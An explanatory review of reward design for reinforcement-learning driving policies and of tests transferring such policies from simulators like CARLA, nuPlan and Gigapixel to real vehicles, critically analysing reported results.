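In CARLA, cars must stop at stop signs. The team watched 117 violations of this rule. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

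The team also tested whether the policy had learned what stop lines mean without being rewarded for it. They built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if both kept a constant speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59 per cent of the scenarios the car on the main road wrongly gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scenario, where the car on the side road then correctly yielded. The two cars share a policy and had learned to avoid each other, but the tests give no evidence that they used the stop lines to do so.

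Nothing in the reward encourages the policy to give way to pedestrians either. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39 per cent. When the pedestrian walked across regardless, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85 per cent, but pedestrians might object to many of the cars that passed behind them.

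A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be fairly easy to add. A penalty for failing to yield at a stop line would be harder, because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle has yielded. A car that slows for a bend can look like one that is giving way, and a car that arrives late may not have had to choose whether to yield. The team suggests learning such behaviour from human driving data instead.

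A missing term can also produce a policy that barely drives. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained policies with 11 published reward designs in CARLA, using the same network architecture and traffic. One design scores −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no reward for progress. The car trained on it collided in only 8 per cent of its drives, but it covered an average of 14 metres per drive.

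### Failures that a better reward would not fix

The Tartu policies at first made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. In PufferDrive, the policy sets the steering angle and acceleration directly, while a car in CARLA responds in a more complicated way. The team solved this with a form of domain randomisation. In training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 that were hidden from the policy, so it had to learn to correct its course however the car responded. This was necessary even to move from one simulator to another.

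Other failures also came from differences between the simulators. The cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, possibly because CARLA's turns were unlike those in Tartu. They also hit light poles, which the team had left out of the policy's observations because CARLA's outlines for them extend over the lane. A designer who saw only the low scores might have tried to fix these failures by adjusting the reward.

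### Wrong weights

By the measure that Knox and colleagues used, the Tartu reward allows frequent crashes. The waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour reaches about 14 per kilometre and gains 3.6 points. It loses 2.4 points if it crashes at that speed with the collision weight at its maximum. Without the small terms, driving scores higher than staying parked unless the car crashes more than once every 660 metres or so.

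Larger weights would not necessarily have made these policies safer. Late in training, vehicles with a very low road-edge weight hit the edge more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car has little to gain from hitting the edge once the penalty exceeds a very small amount. Many of the remaining failures look like a lack of skill. Of 56 failures the team examined in Waymax, 18 per cent involved driving too close to the edge and hitting it. In another 14 per cent, the car turned away too sharply and hit the edge with its rear end.

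The comparison by Huang and colleagues has a clearer example of a wrong weight. One reward was a hand-tuned sum of terms for speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering. The car trained with it drove fastest, averaging 25 kilometres per hour, but collided in 29 per cent of its drives. Huang and colleagues conclude that this reward puts efficiency ahead of safety.

### One reward for progress instead of a sum

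Weighted sums of reward terms remain common. For example, *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one that combines scores for the quality of the model's predictions, actions and paths with a score for the format of its output. *CaRL* argues for a single main reward and compares it with the sum used by Roach, a popular planner for CARLA.

Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with values from a rule-based planner. Matching the planner's speed was a poor proxy for making progress, because the desired speed at a red light is zero and a stationary car there earns the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay put during the green phase and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down near green lights, presumably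 to raise their chance of catching a red.

CaRL's reward for each step is

$$r_t = c_t \prod_k p_{t,k} - T$$

Here *c* is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor *p* is between 0 and 1, and drops below 1 for problems such as speeding. Serious infractions end the drive, and *T* is an extra penalty of 1 point for colliding or running a red light. A route contains only 100 points in total, so the car cannot earn extra points by waiting at a light.

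Which reward worked better depended on the size of the mini-batch, the set of driving steps over which PPO averages each adjustment of the network. With 256 steps per mini-batch, policies trained with Roach's sum had an average CARLA score of 34, and those trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 steps, the sum's policies scored 2 and the simple reward's scored 38. On many routes, the policies trained with the sum had settled into standing still, which earns good rewards for position and direction. A simple reward gives less guidance at each step, so it seems to need larger mini-batches.

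Larger mini-batches also make it easier to train with many simulators in parallel. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps, with mini-batches of 16,384, raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64, the best result for a learned planner in the comparison. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it received information about which hazards would appear.

The reward is more complicated than its formula suggests, because people had to write six conditions that end the drive and five factors that reduce the reward. They also had to choose thresholds. For example, a car may stray up to 30 metres from its route, and the reward falls with speeding until it reaches zero at 8 kilometres per hour over the limit. One factor penalizes distance from the lane centre because, without it, the policy learned to drive but did not keep to the lanes.

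The number of points a car loses by crashing also depends on where it crashes. Without discounting, a crash halfway along the route loses 51 points, which are the 50 the car could still have earned and the penalty of 1. A crash with 2 per cent of the route left loses only 3. A car that crashes halfway scores 49, while one that stays parked scores 0, so this reward fails the audit's test of preferences in the same way as many earlier rewards.

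Scenes in nuPlan last 15 seconds, and under the original reward, a car that completed its route early could earn nothing more by avoiding a crash, so policies drove aggressively. The team therefore added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points. As people would want, a car that stops at once and stays there can now earn more (60 points) than one that crashes halfway through the scene and the route (about 50). The team also dropped the penalties for running red lights and stop signs, because nuPlan does not score these violations and its recordings often show the human driver committing them, partly because of labelling errors.

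After 500 million steps, this policy scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. A second version added rewards for time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, weighted as in nuPlan's scoring formula. After a billion steps, it scored 93.9 with recorded traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic. Other papers list two scores for CaRL on the reactive test, 90.60 and 93.12, which therefore come from policies trained with different rewards.

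The best nuPlan result came from bringing back a weighted-sum reward, though some of the gain may be due to the extra training. In preliminary experiments, the same sum worked badly in CARLA because policies got stuck on not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, which makes this less likely. A reward that works in one simulator may therefore fail in another.

### Reward conditioning

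Reward conditioning postpones the choice of weights until after training. In the Tartu results, the weights affected how the cars drove. Vehicles rewarded for driving at a set position up to 30 centimetres to one side of the lane centre usually drove close to that position. Pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but accounted for 8 per cent of collisions.

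Careless drivers also affected careful ones, so a high weight does not guarantee few collisions in this traffic. At least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1 in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent of all pairs if the program draws the weights independently. Raising the other driver's weight made little difference.

People still have to choose the terms, the range of each weight and the settings for the finished car. No setting can make up for a missing term, such as one for yielding at stop lines. Setting every weight to its maximum, as Sisask and colleagues did, also fixes the ratios between the weights. With those settings, the car loses 0.1 points for a second of hard braking and at least 1 for a collision, so braking hard to avoid a crash is worthwhile. If the maximum for comfort had been 0.2 instead of 0.01, the car would often have lost more points by braking hard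 than by crashing.

*CaRL* suggests that conditioning increases the amount of training needed, since one network has to learn many driving styles. The nuPlan-tuned version of CaRL trained for a billion steps and Gigaflow for a trillion, and they reached nearly the same score. These totals exaggerate the difference, because Gigaflow's includes steps for every road user and CaRL's only those for its own car. CaRL also trained on nuPlan scenes, and Gigaflow did not.

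A designer can also switch between complete reward functions. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a separate reward function for each of three passenger requests: drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. The fast-driving reward gives points for a correct stop, such as at a red light, and deducts the same number for an unnecessary one. The designer has to define which stops are unnecessary, and if the definition overlooks a good reason to stop, the policy learns to keep going in that situation.

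### Ranked rules

A rulebook ranks rules by priority instead of weighting them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the method at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so if a collision is unavoidable, a slower one violates the rule less.

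Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less than *y*. For example, a car can cross a double line to avoid an obstacle if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. Unlike in a weighted sum, no amount of comfort or progress can make up for violating a higher-ranked rule.

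The ranking can lead a car into a faster collision, which a designer may not expect. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

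Rulebooks can also still depend on numbers that designers choose. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend them as an ordering that needs no thresholds, but the rules themselves can contain thresholds. For instance, a car breaks the rule for passing a parked car only when it leaves a gap smaller than a chosen distance. A rulebook can include weights as well, because Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. When they merged a rule against changing lanes close to a junction with one against sharp turns, the car's path depended on the weight.

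Their system used about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They think human safety belongs at the top and the other priorities are open to discussion. They argue that public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the most important ones.

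Censi and colleagues used rulebooks with a planner that searches for the best path, not with reinforcement learning. The planner can find many paths that it predicts will be free of collisions, then use lower-ranked rules to choose between them. In reinforcement learning, almost every way of driving has some small chance of a collision, so a strict ranking of rules without thresholds could leave the car parked.

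Training on an average of the rules avoids this problem but loses their priorities. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), an action scores +1 for each relevant traffic rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, and the reward is based on the average. An action that satisfies nine rules and breaks one scores 0.8 before a small bonus, whichever rule it breaks. The reward also deducts points for departing from an expert's action, so the system still depends on demonstrations.

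### Rewards learned from people

A program can estimate the priorities from human judgements. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts with a rulebook and a set of driving examples for which people have stated their preferences. The program swaps the priorities of two groups of rules and checks whether the rulebook then matches those preferences more often. The adjusted rulebooks matched people's preferences significantly more often than the original. A more conservative variant swaps only neighbouring groups, for cases where the experts' order is mostly right.

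People still have to write the rules, choose the examples and give the judgements, and those judgements are labels. If the examples contain few dangerous situations, they provide little evidence about which safety rule should come first. A rulebook can then match people's judgements on most ordinary driving and still rank the rules in the wrong order for an emergency.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of stated preferences. It searches for a reward function under which the recorded human driving scores better than the alternatives. Abouelazm and colleagues cite some work that learns the complete reward and some that learns only the weights of terms an engineer has chosen. They note that the method needs a lot of computation and varied recordings.

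*IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a driving model in three stages. The model first learns to imitate human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning then trains a second model to predict rewards, and reinforcement learning uses these predictions to improve the driving model. Engineers no longer have to write every part of the reward, but the method needs human examples, so it loses much of the independence from labelled data that makes reinforcement learning attractive.

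Demonstrations also leave the reward uncertain. If a driver keeps two metres away from parked cars, the reason may be opening doors or potholes, and a reward for avoiding either would fit the recording. On a smooth road, however, a car rewarded only for avoiding potholes might pass closer to the parked cars. Human recordings contain few crashes, so a learned reward may be least accurate, and easiest to exploit, in the situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

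### Rewards from vision-language models

A vision-language model connects images with text, so a designer can describe good driving in words. The simplest method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentence fits the image. Huang and colleagues compare a view of the traffic from above with two sentences, one describing a clear road without accidents and the other describing two cars that have collided. The reward rises with similarity to the first sentence and falls with similarity to the second.

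Fixed sentences cannot describe every hazard. DriveVLM-RL therefore adds a second score when a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal in the camera image. A larger model processes several recent frames and describes the risk, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. CLIP then measures how closely the image matches this description, and a closer match lowers the reward. The finished car uses none of these models, so their slow responses do not delay its driving.

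Huang and colleagues trained policies with this reward and with earlier ones that use language models. The table shows averages from the end of three training runs:

| Source of the reward | Distance per drive | Drives with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code written by a language model (Revolve-auto) | 1,284 m | 93% | 0.81 |
| Similarity to a dangerous scene (LORD) | 111 m | 6% | 60.92 |
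| Similarity to a safe and a dangerous scene (VLM-RL) | 807 m | 41% | 1.50 |
| Fixed sentences and risk descriptions (DriveVLM-RL) | 1,347 m | 19% | 1.61 |

LORD had few collisions per drive because its cars hardly moved, the same failure as with the hand-written reward that only penalized collisions. DriveVLM-RL did best on distance and had a collision in far fewer drives than Revolve-auto, but its collision rate per kilometre was twice as high, so the case for its safety depends on which measure a reader trusts. The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because a collision in 19 per cent of drives that average 1.35 kilometres would suggest about 0.14 collisions per kilometre, not 1.61. The published rate may be an average of the rates for separate drives, in which case a crash just after the start would count heavily.

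Huang and colleagues also removed the explicit collision penalty and report that collision rates stayed low. They conclude that the policy can learn safety from the descriptions of risk alone. However, a collision still ends the drive, so a car that crashes is still penalized by losing the points it could have earned afterwards, up to 1 for each step of good driving.

People still made many of the decisions in this system. They wrote the two sentences, ten sample descriptions of hazards and the list of objects that trigger the larger model. They also chose how to convert similarity into a target speed. A combined score of −0.1 or less gives a target of zero, and a score of 0.2 or more gives the maximum speed. Between those scores, a change of 0.03 shifts the target by a tenth of the maximum. The final reward multiplies the match with this target speed by three hand-written factors for lane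 position, direction and stability. *DriveMind* (Wasif and Moore, 2025) likewise combines language-based rewards with explicit limits on speed, lane position and stability.

The models introduce new errors. If the detector misses a cyclist, the second score is zero and only the fixed sentences remain. A wrong description can be worse. The reward falls when the image fits the description of the risk, and a description of something that is not there fits poorly, so it deducts less. The target speed can then be higher than with an accurate description, while a person is in front of the car.

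Models trained specifically to judge driving may make fewer such mistakes. *DriveReward* (2026) describes a vision-language model that takes a front-view image and instructions, then writes out its reasoning and a score for a proposed path. Its designers added a geometry component so that the model could judge, for example, whether a path leaves the drivable area, which a simulator with an exact map can check with a few lines of code.

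## Tests of transfer from simulation to real vehicles

Almost all the scores reported so far come from simulators. Several groups have also put reward-trained policies into full-size vehicles, where they followed paths, avoided obstacles and stopped for pedestrians without further training on the road. Most of these tests were short, slow and run on closed tracks without other traffic. They show that transfer is possible, but they are not enough to estimate how often the cars would crash.

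### Four parts of the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in a real vehicle. Part of it comes from vehicle dynamics, meaning how a vehicle responds to its controls. Many simulators use the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel and assumes that neither slips sideways. If *L* is the distance between the axles and δ is the angle of the front wheel, the car drives in a circle of radius

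$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}$$

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on a simulated car with axles 2.875 metres apart and moved it to a van with axles 3.67 metres apart. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car needs a steering angle of 8.2 degrees. At the same angle, the van would follow a circle with a radius of 25.5 metres and run wide.

Engineers can correct for a known wheelbase, but other properties change from day to day. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, list tyre temperature and pressure, the road surface and the vehicle's load, and consider it infeasible to model them all accurately. Real steering and brakes also respond with a delay, and at 40 kilometres per hour a car travels 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second. A policy trained without this delay keeps turning the wheel because the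 car has not yet reacted, and then has to steer back. Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, saw strong oscillations and late manoeuvres when they applied their policy's commands directly to a real vehicle. The vehicle failed to take the first curve, drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it.

Sensing also differs between simulation and the road, because a simulator can supply exact positions that a real car has to estimate. Huang and colleagues mapped the road ahead using images from a single camera. A neural network assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or vehicle, and a geometric formula then places the pixel on the ground, assuming that the road is flat. An error in the camera's angle causes larger position errors for more distant points. The van's camera is 1.7 metres above the road, so if the nose dips by half a degree under braking, a point 5 metres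 ahead seems 15 centimetres farther away than it is, and a point 20 metres ahead seems 2.3 metres farther.

In a test on 200 simulated images, these maps marked 51 per cent of the area as road, while the true figure was 31 per cent. The mapped outlines of other vehicles hardly overlapped the true ones. Objects can also hide one another. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that a camera-based student may be unable to work out why a teacher with exact positions acts as it does. For example, the teacher may brake for a pedestrian whom the student cannot see behind a van.

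Real drivers also behave differently from simulated ones. A car that tries to smooth out motorway traffic may leave a large gap in front, and other drivers may move into it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single-lane simulator based on recorded motorway drives, in which nobody could cut in. The researchers added a lane-changing model fitted to data. Without it, a policy might learn to rely on gaps that other drivers would soon fill on a real motorway.

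The simulator may also lack situations that occur on the road. Huang and colleagues trained their policy in one of the CARLA simulator's towns. When given exact positions, it succeeded on 57 per cent of new routes in that town, but on between 0 and 10 per cent in four other CARLA towns with the same vehicle and sensing. A real city is likely to differ from the training town at least as much as another simulated town does.

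### Why training exaggerates performance

A policy's score in a simulator is its real score plus an error, which may be positive or negative:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Even if the simulator's errors average zero over all policies, the error for the policy with the highest simulated score is likely to be positive. Suppose that 1,000 policies all have a real score of 50 and that the simulator adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score will be about 66 on average. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it repeatedly changes the policy to raise the simulated score, and some of those changes exploit faults in the simulator. For instance, if the simulated tyres never slip, the policy can save time by taking bends so fast that a real car would leave the road.

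Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, call this simulation-optimisation bias. One defence is to make the simulated vehicle less capable than the real one. MILER limited the simulated vehicle's acceleration and braking to 2 metres per second squared, and limited its sideways acceleration so that it could not take bends too fast.

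Domain randomisation is a more general defence. Instead of training in one simulator, the program draws new settings ξ for each drive from a distribution *P*, and the policy maximises its average return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\,[J(\pi,\xi)]$$

The randomised settings can include the vehicle's mass, the stiffness of its tyres, delays, sensor noise or the colours in an image. A policy that relies on one exact tyre stiffness does badly in most drives, where the stiffness is different, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. The Tartu policies needed random steering and acceleration gains even to transfer from one simulator to another.

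The designer has to choose parameter ranges that include the real vehicle's values. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy may still fail on the road, and if they are too wide, it has to drive cautiously enough to handle vehicles very different from the real one. Randomisation also cannot remove a fault that every version of the simulator shares. For example, if the vehicle model leaves out skidding, the policy cannot learn about it from variations in mass or wheelbase.

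### How fast and how realistic simulators are

Abstract simulators such as Gigaflow describe the world as a list of objects and lanes. They are the fastest kind, and some run millions of steps per second, but they produce no images. Simulators built on game engines, such as CARLA, draw towns in which artists and engineers have modelled everything by hand.

Other simulators rebuild recorded drives. Many of them use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Each has a position, a size and orientation, a colour and an opacity. To draw an image, the program projects the ellipsoids onto the camera's image plane and combines their colours from front to back at every pixel:

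$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here *c* is the colour of an ellipsoid and α its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60 and 20 per cent of the final colour, and those behind them provide the rest. To build the scene, the program draws it from the positions of the recording car's cameras, compares the results with the real images and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference.

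The program can then draw the scene from positions where the car never was, which closed-loop driving requires. But it only has data on what the cameras saw. If the car passed to the left of a parked lorry, the cameras didn't record the lorry's right side, and a policy that drives on that side may receive distorted images. The weather and light also stay as they were during the recording unless the designers add a way to change them.

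According to KE:SAI, the newer version of NAVSIM draws extra views of these scenes before the test begins, at other positions, angles and speeds. It gives more weight to the views the policy is likely to reach. AlpaSim, the simulator in KE:SAI's challenge with NVIDIA, instead draws new images after every action. Policies in that challenge must fit into 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and aim to produce ten plans per second, because a system that exceeds a vehicle's computing limits can still score well on NAVSIM.

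Researchers also train policies in reconstructed scenes, as RAD does. NVIDIA offers software for this called AlpaGym, and lists its storage needs as about 1.5 gigabytes per scene and 1.5 terabytes for the full set. The sample reward adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions and for leaving the road. It also slightly penalizes distance from the recorded path, so a human demonstration still affects training.

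Learned world models are neural networks trained on driving videos to predict the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. They can generate new situations and do not need a separate reconstruction of each scene. However, vehicles in the generated images may change shape or vanish, and reinforcement learning may exploit such errors too.

Rowe and colleagues consider game engines, reconstructed scenes and generative simulators too slow for large-scale self-play. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws camera views of a very simple world and runs at 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. At 512 by 512 pixels, it produces images about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, which uses Gaussian splatting.

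| Type of simulator | Example | What the policy receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract objects | OpenGigaflow | Exact positions and speeds | No camera images |
| Simple shapes | Gigapixel | Images of boxes and strips | Images look nothing like a street |
| Game engine | CARLA | Drawn images or exact positions | Only what people have built |
| Reconstructed drives | HUGSIM, AlpaSim | Near-photographic images | Less reliable away from the recorded path |
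| Learned world model | Video prediction networks | Generated images | May break the laws of physics |

### A digital twin of one car

Voogd and colleagues, at Siemens and Delft University of Technology, tested whether a more realistic vehicle model improves transfer. They used a digital twin, a detailed model of a particular car whose properties engineers had measured. Their policy steered the car along a path, while a conventional controller set the speed. The policy's reward was highest when it kept the car on the path and pointed along it, and steered gently.

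Training began on artificial paths and continued on paths recorded with the real car, a small electric SimRod. The program also varied the twin's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness. The team then put three policies into the SimRod in a closed parking lot in Leuven, Belgium, without training them any further. The table gives their average distance from the path:

| How the policy trained | In the detailed simulator | In the real car |
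|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model, with recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Digital twin, artificial paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Digital twin, with recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |

The policy that performed best in the detailed simulator was not the best in the real car, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have chosen the wrong one. The bicycle-model policy was trained in a different simulator from the one used to rank it, so we cannot tell whether it exploited a particular simulator fault.

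The averages cover eight paths in simulation and three or four in the parking lot, so the columns are hard to compare directly. On the paths that the team tested in both, the bicycle-model policy's error was 1.55 to 4.75 times as large in the real car as in the simulator. For the digital-twin policy with recorded paths, it was 1.05 to 1.60 times as large. On one path, however, this policy's error was 59 centimetres, slightly more than that of either of the other policies.

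The steering wheel sometimes locked at random during these trials. The policy usually returned to the path, although nobody had trained it for this fault. The digital twin was more realistic than the bicycle model but slower, taking 11.7 hours to run 100,000 steps instead of 42 minutes.

### Letting a virtual car go first

Steinecker and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich kept the simple vehicle model but changed how the policy controls the car. During the drive, the on-board computer simulates a virtual car that starts in the same place as the real one. The policy drives the virtual car, which responds exactly as it did in training. Conventional controllers then steer and accelerate the real car so that it follows the virtual one a tenth of a second behind.

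If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for one step. If the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once. The team trained a second network to copy the policy and predict its next four seconds of driving, so the computer always has the steps it needs for these adjustments.

The team tested the method on a 1.9-kilometre closed, paved track at up to about 40 kilometres per hour. The real car deviated sideways from the virtual car's path by 2.9 centimetres on average and 18.5 centimetres at most. These figures measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one, but they are weak evidence of how well the policy plans. Planning was easy here because a person had already driven the route and the computer reused that path and speed. The car also used precise satellite positioning and had no obstacles to avoid. The team expects the method to fail if the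 two cars respond very differently, for example when the real one drifts sideways.

In the MILER tests a year later, the group added cameras, a laser scanner and fixed obstacles. A perception network turns the sensor readings into a map with four classes: drivable, partly drivable (such as grass), blocked and unknown. The simulator uses the same four classes, so it doesn't need to produce realistic images. Its 3,800 training maps come from a random pattern generator of the kind used to create landscapes in Minecraft. A billion steps of training took 68 hours on one graphics processor. The same training would have taken more than 13 years at the speed of the Siemens digital twin.

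The same policy drove two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, around a 3-kilometre track with hairpin bends, barriers, containers and tall grass. Each attempted three laps. They reached 33.6 kilometres per hour and covered 17.3 kilometres without human intervention. The second vehicle did not finish its last lap because it stopped in front of a narrow gap. It was getting dark and raining, and the perception network made the gap look too small.

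In a separate comparison on an easier track, perception contributed to the differences between the vehicles. Their paths were on average 12.4 centimetres apart when each used its own sensors and 7.8 centimetres apart when both received the same map. Sharing the map also reduced the average difference in speed by about half.

The policy drove 17.3 kilometres without a crash. Under the statistical rule for crash-free test drives, that distance rules out only crash rates above about one per 6 kilometres on that track, at 95 per cent confidence. The track had no moving road users. Even after a billion steps, the policy had not learned to swing out before a hairpin bend as a human driver would, so Steinecker and colleagues are considering adding recordings of human driving.

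### A van on streets in Wisconsin

Huang and colleagues tested a policy from DriveVLM-RL, which uses vision-language models to calculate the reward, on a van. The policy outputs a desired speed and the curvature of the path, and a conventional controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking for the particular vehicle. Adjusting the system to the van took about 30 minutes.

The policy first trained in CARLA with exact maps, then with maps made from simulated camera images. It succeeded on 57 per cent of test routes with direct control and exact maps, 37 per cent with the new outputs, and 27 per cent with both the new outputs and the camera maps. The original policy succeeded on 20 per cent when given camera maps without adaptation. The adapted policy therefore completed 8 of 30 drives and the original 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the adapted policy's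 22 failures, 13 were for running red lights and 9 were collisions.

The road tests took place on one day in December 2025 in Madison, Wisconsin, with a Ford E-Transit van, a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour and a safety driver. For comparison, the team also tested a policy from the older method VLM-RL, whose reward uses only fixed sentences. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task:

| Task | Successes, DriveVLM-RL | Successes, VLM-RL |
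|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Responding to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of the 20 attempts with DriveVLM-RL and in 16 with VLM-RL. Part of this gap may come from luck in training, because the team trained only one transferable policy with each reward. The van succeeded more often than the simulated car because its tasks were much easier. The simulated routes had traffic lights and 80 other road users, while the van's streets were straight or gently curved.

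The paper describes this as transfer without real-world training data, which is true of the driving policy. But the network that recognised roads and vehicles was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The van also followed a route that a person had driven beforehand.

### What the transfer bound guarantees

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the policy's return in the real vehicle:

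$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{sim}} - C_1\varepsilon_{\text{seg}} - C_2\varepsilon_{\text{pid}} - \frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first error, ε_seg, measures mistakes in assigning pixels to classes. The second, ε_pid, measures how inaccurately the vehicle carries out the policy's commands. The third, δ, is an upper limit on the difference between the observations in the final stage of training and those on the road. This difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. The constants *C* depend on the reward, the policy and the length of the drive.

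The bound separates problems that engineers can work on independently, such as better image recognition and more accurate control, but it is an extremely weak guarantee. The discount factor γ was 0.98, so dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the last error by 2,500. In the more detailed version of that term, *C*₃ is twice the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 50, and a δ of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed return by 50. A policy with a perfect score in simulation could then earn nothing on the road without violating the bound. Real and simulated camera maps almost certainly differ by more than 1 per cent.

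The bound also applies to the expected return and does not limit the number of crashes. It assumes observations on the road resemble those in training, and the tests in other CARLA towns suggest this condition is hard to meet.

### Gigapixel: self-play from camera images

Rowe and colleagues developed Gigapixel because policies trained in fast self-play simulators cannot use cameras. It draws vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles as boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small balls. The images look nothing like a real street, but they contain the positions and distances the policy needs for planning.

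A teacher first learns to drive from exact positions through self-play with rewards, as in Gigaflow, for 25 billion steps. A camera-based student then controls all the vehicles in Gigapixel. From each situation the student reaches, the teacher drives on in a copy of the simulation, and the student learns to predict the teacher's path. This method is a form of DAgger and takes much less computation than training on images with rewards. In a comparison with a small network, it reached the same driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

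The last stage adapts the student to real images using pairs, each containing a real photograph and a Gigapixel picture of the same scene. The program freezes the planning part of the network and adjusts the perception part until the photograph produces nearly the same internal values and the same path as the Gigapixel picture. This stage doesn't use human driving paths as correct answers. However, drawing the Gigapixel picture requires the positions of the road users and lanes, so the method still depends on recordings that include them. Rowe and colleagues note that such pairs are harder to obtain from raw sensor recordings alone.

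In HUGSIM, whose images come from reconstructed drives, the adapted policy scored 38.5 out of 100 and completed half of its routes on average. The same network scored 35.7 when trained to imitate human drivers. DriveZero's camera-based student scored higher than both, at 46.6. In a simpler version of the student that proposes only one path, matching the internal values raised the score from 18.5 to 33.2.

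The imitation-trained policy outscored the Gigapixel policy, 32.5 to 21.6, in HUGSIM's most difficult scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues watched the drives and found that the imitation policy often escaped by driving fast, while the Gigapixel policy gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the average collision speed was 5.27 metres per second for the imitation policy and 1.95 for the Gigapixel policy. The result is a good example of the gap in other road users' behaviour, because a policy trained among copies of itself may never have met vehicles that tried to hit it.

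None of these results comes from tests on real roads. HUGSIM tests whether the policy can handle realistic images, but its vehicle is simulated. Gigapixel's world has no debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or changes in light, so the policy cannot learn to handle them by training there.

### Learning on the road, and a test on Interstate 24

A car can avoid the sim-to-real gap by learning on the road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), from the British company Wayve, describes a car that learned to follow a lane using images from one camera. The policy started with random values and improved within a few drives, and all the computation ran on board. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control.

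This reward needs no map, annotated images or human path to copy, but a person must decide, on every drive, when the car has become unsafe. A nervous driver who intervenes early will produce a different reward from a relaxed one. The reward also does not distinguish smooth driving from weaving if the safety driver tolerates both.

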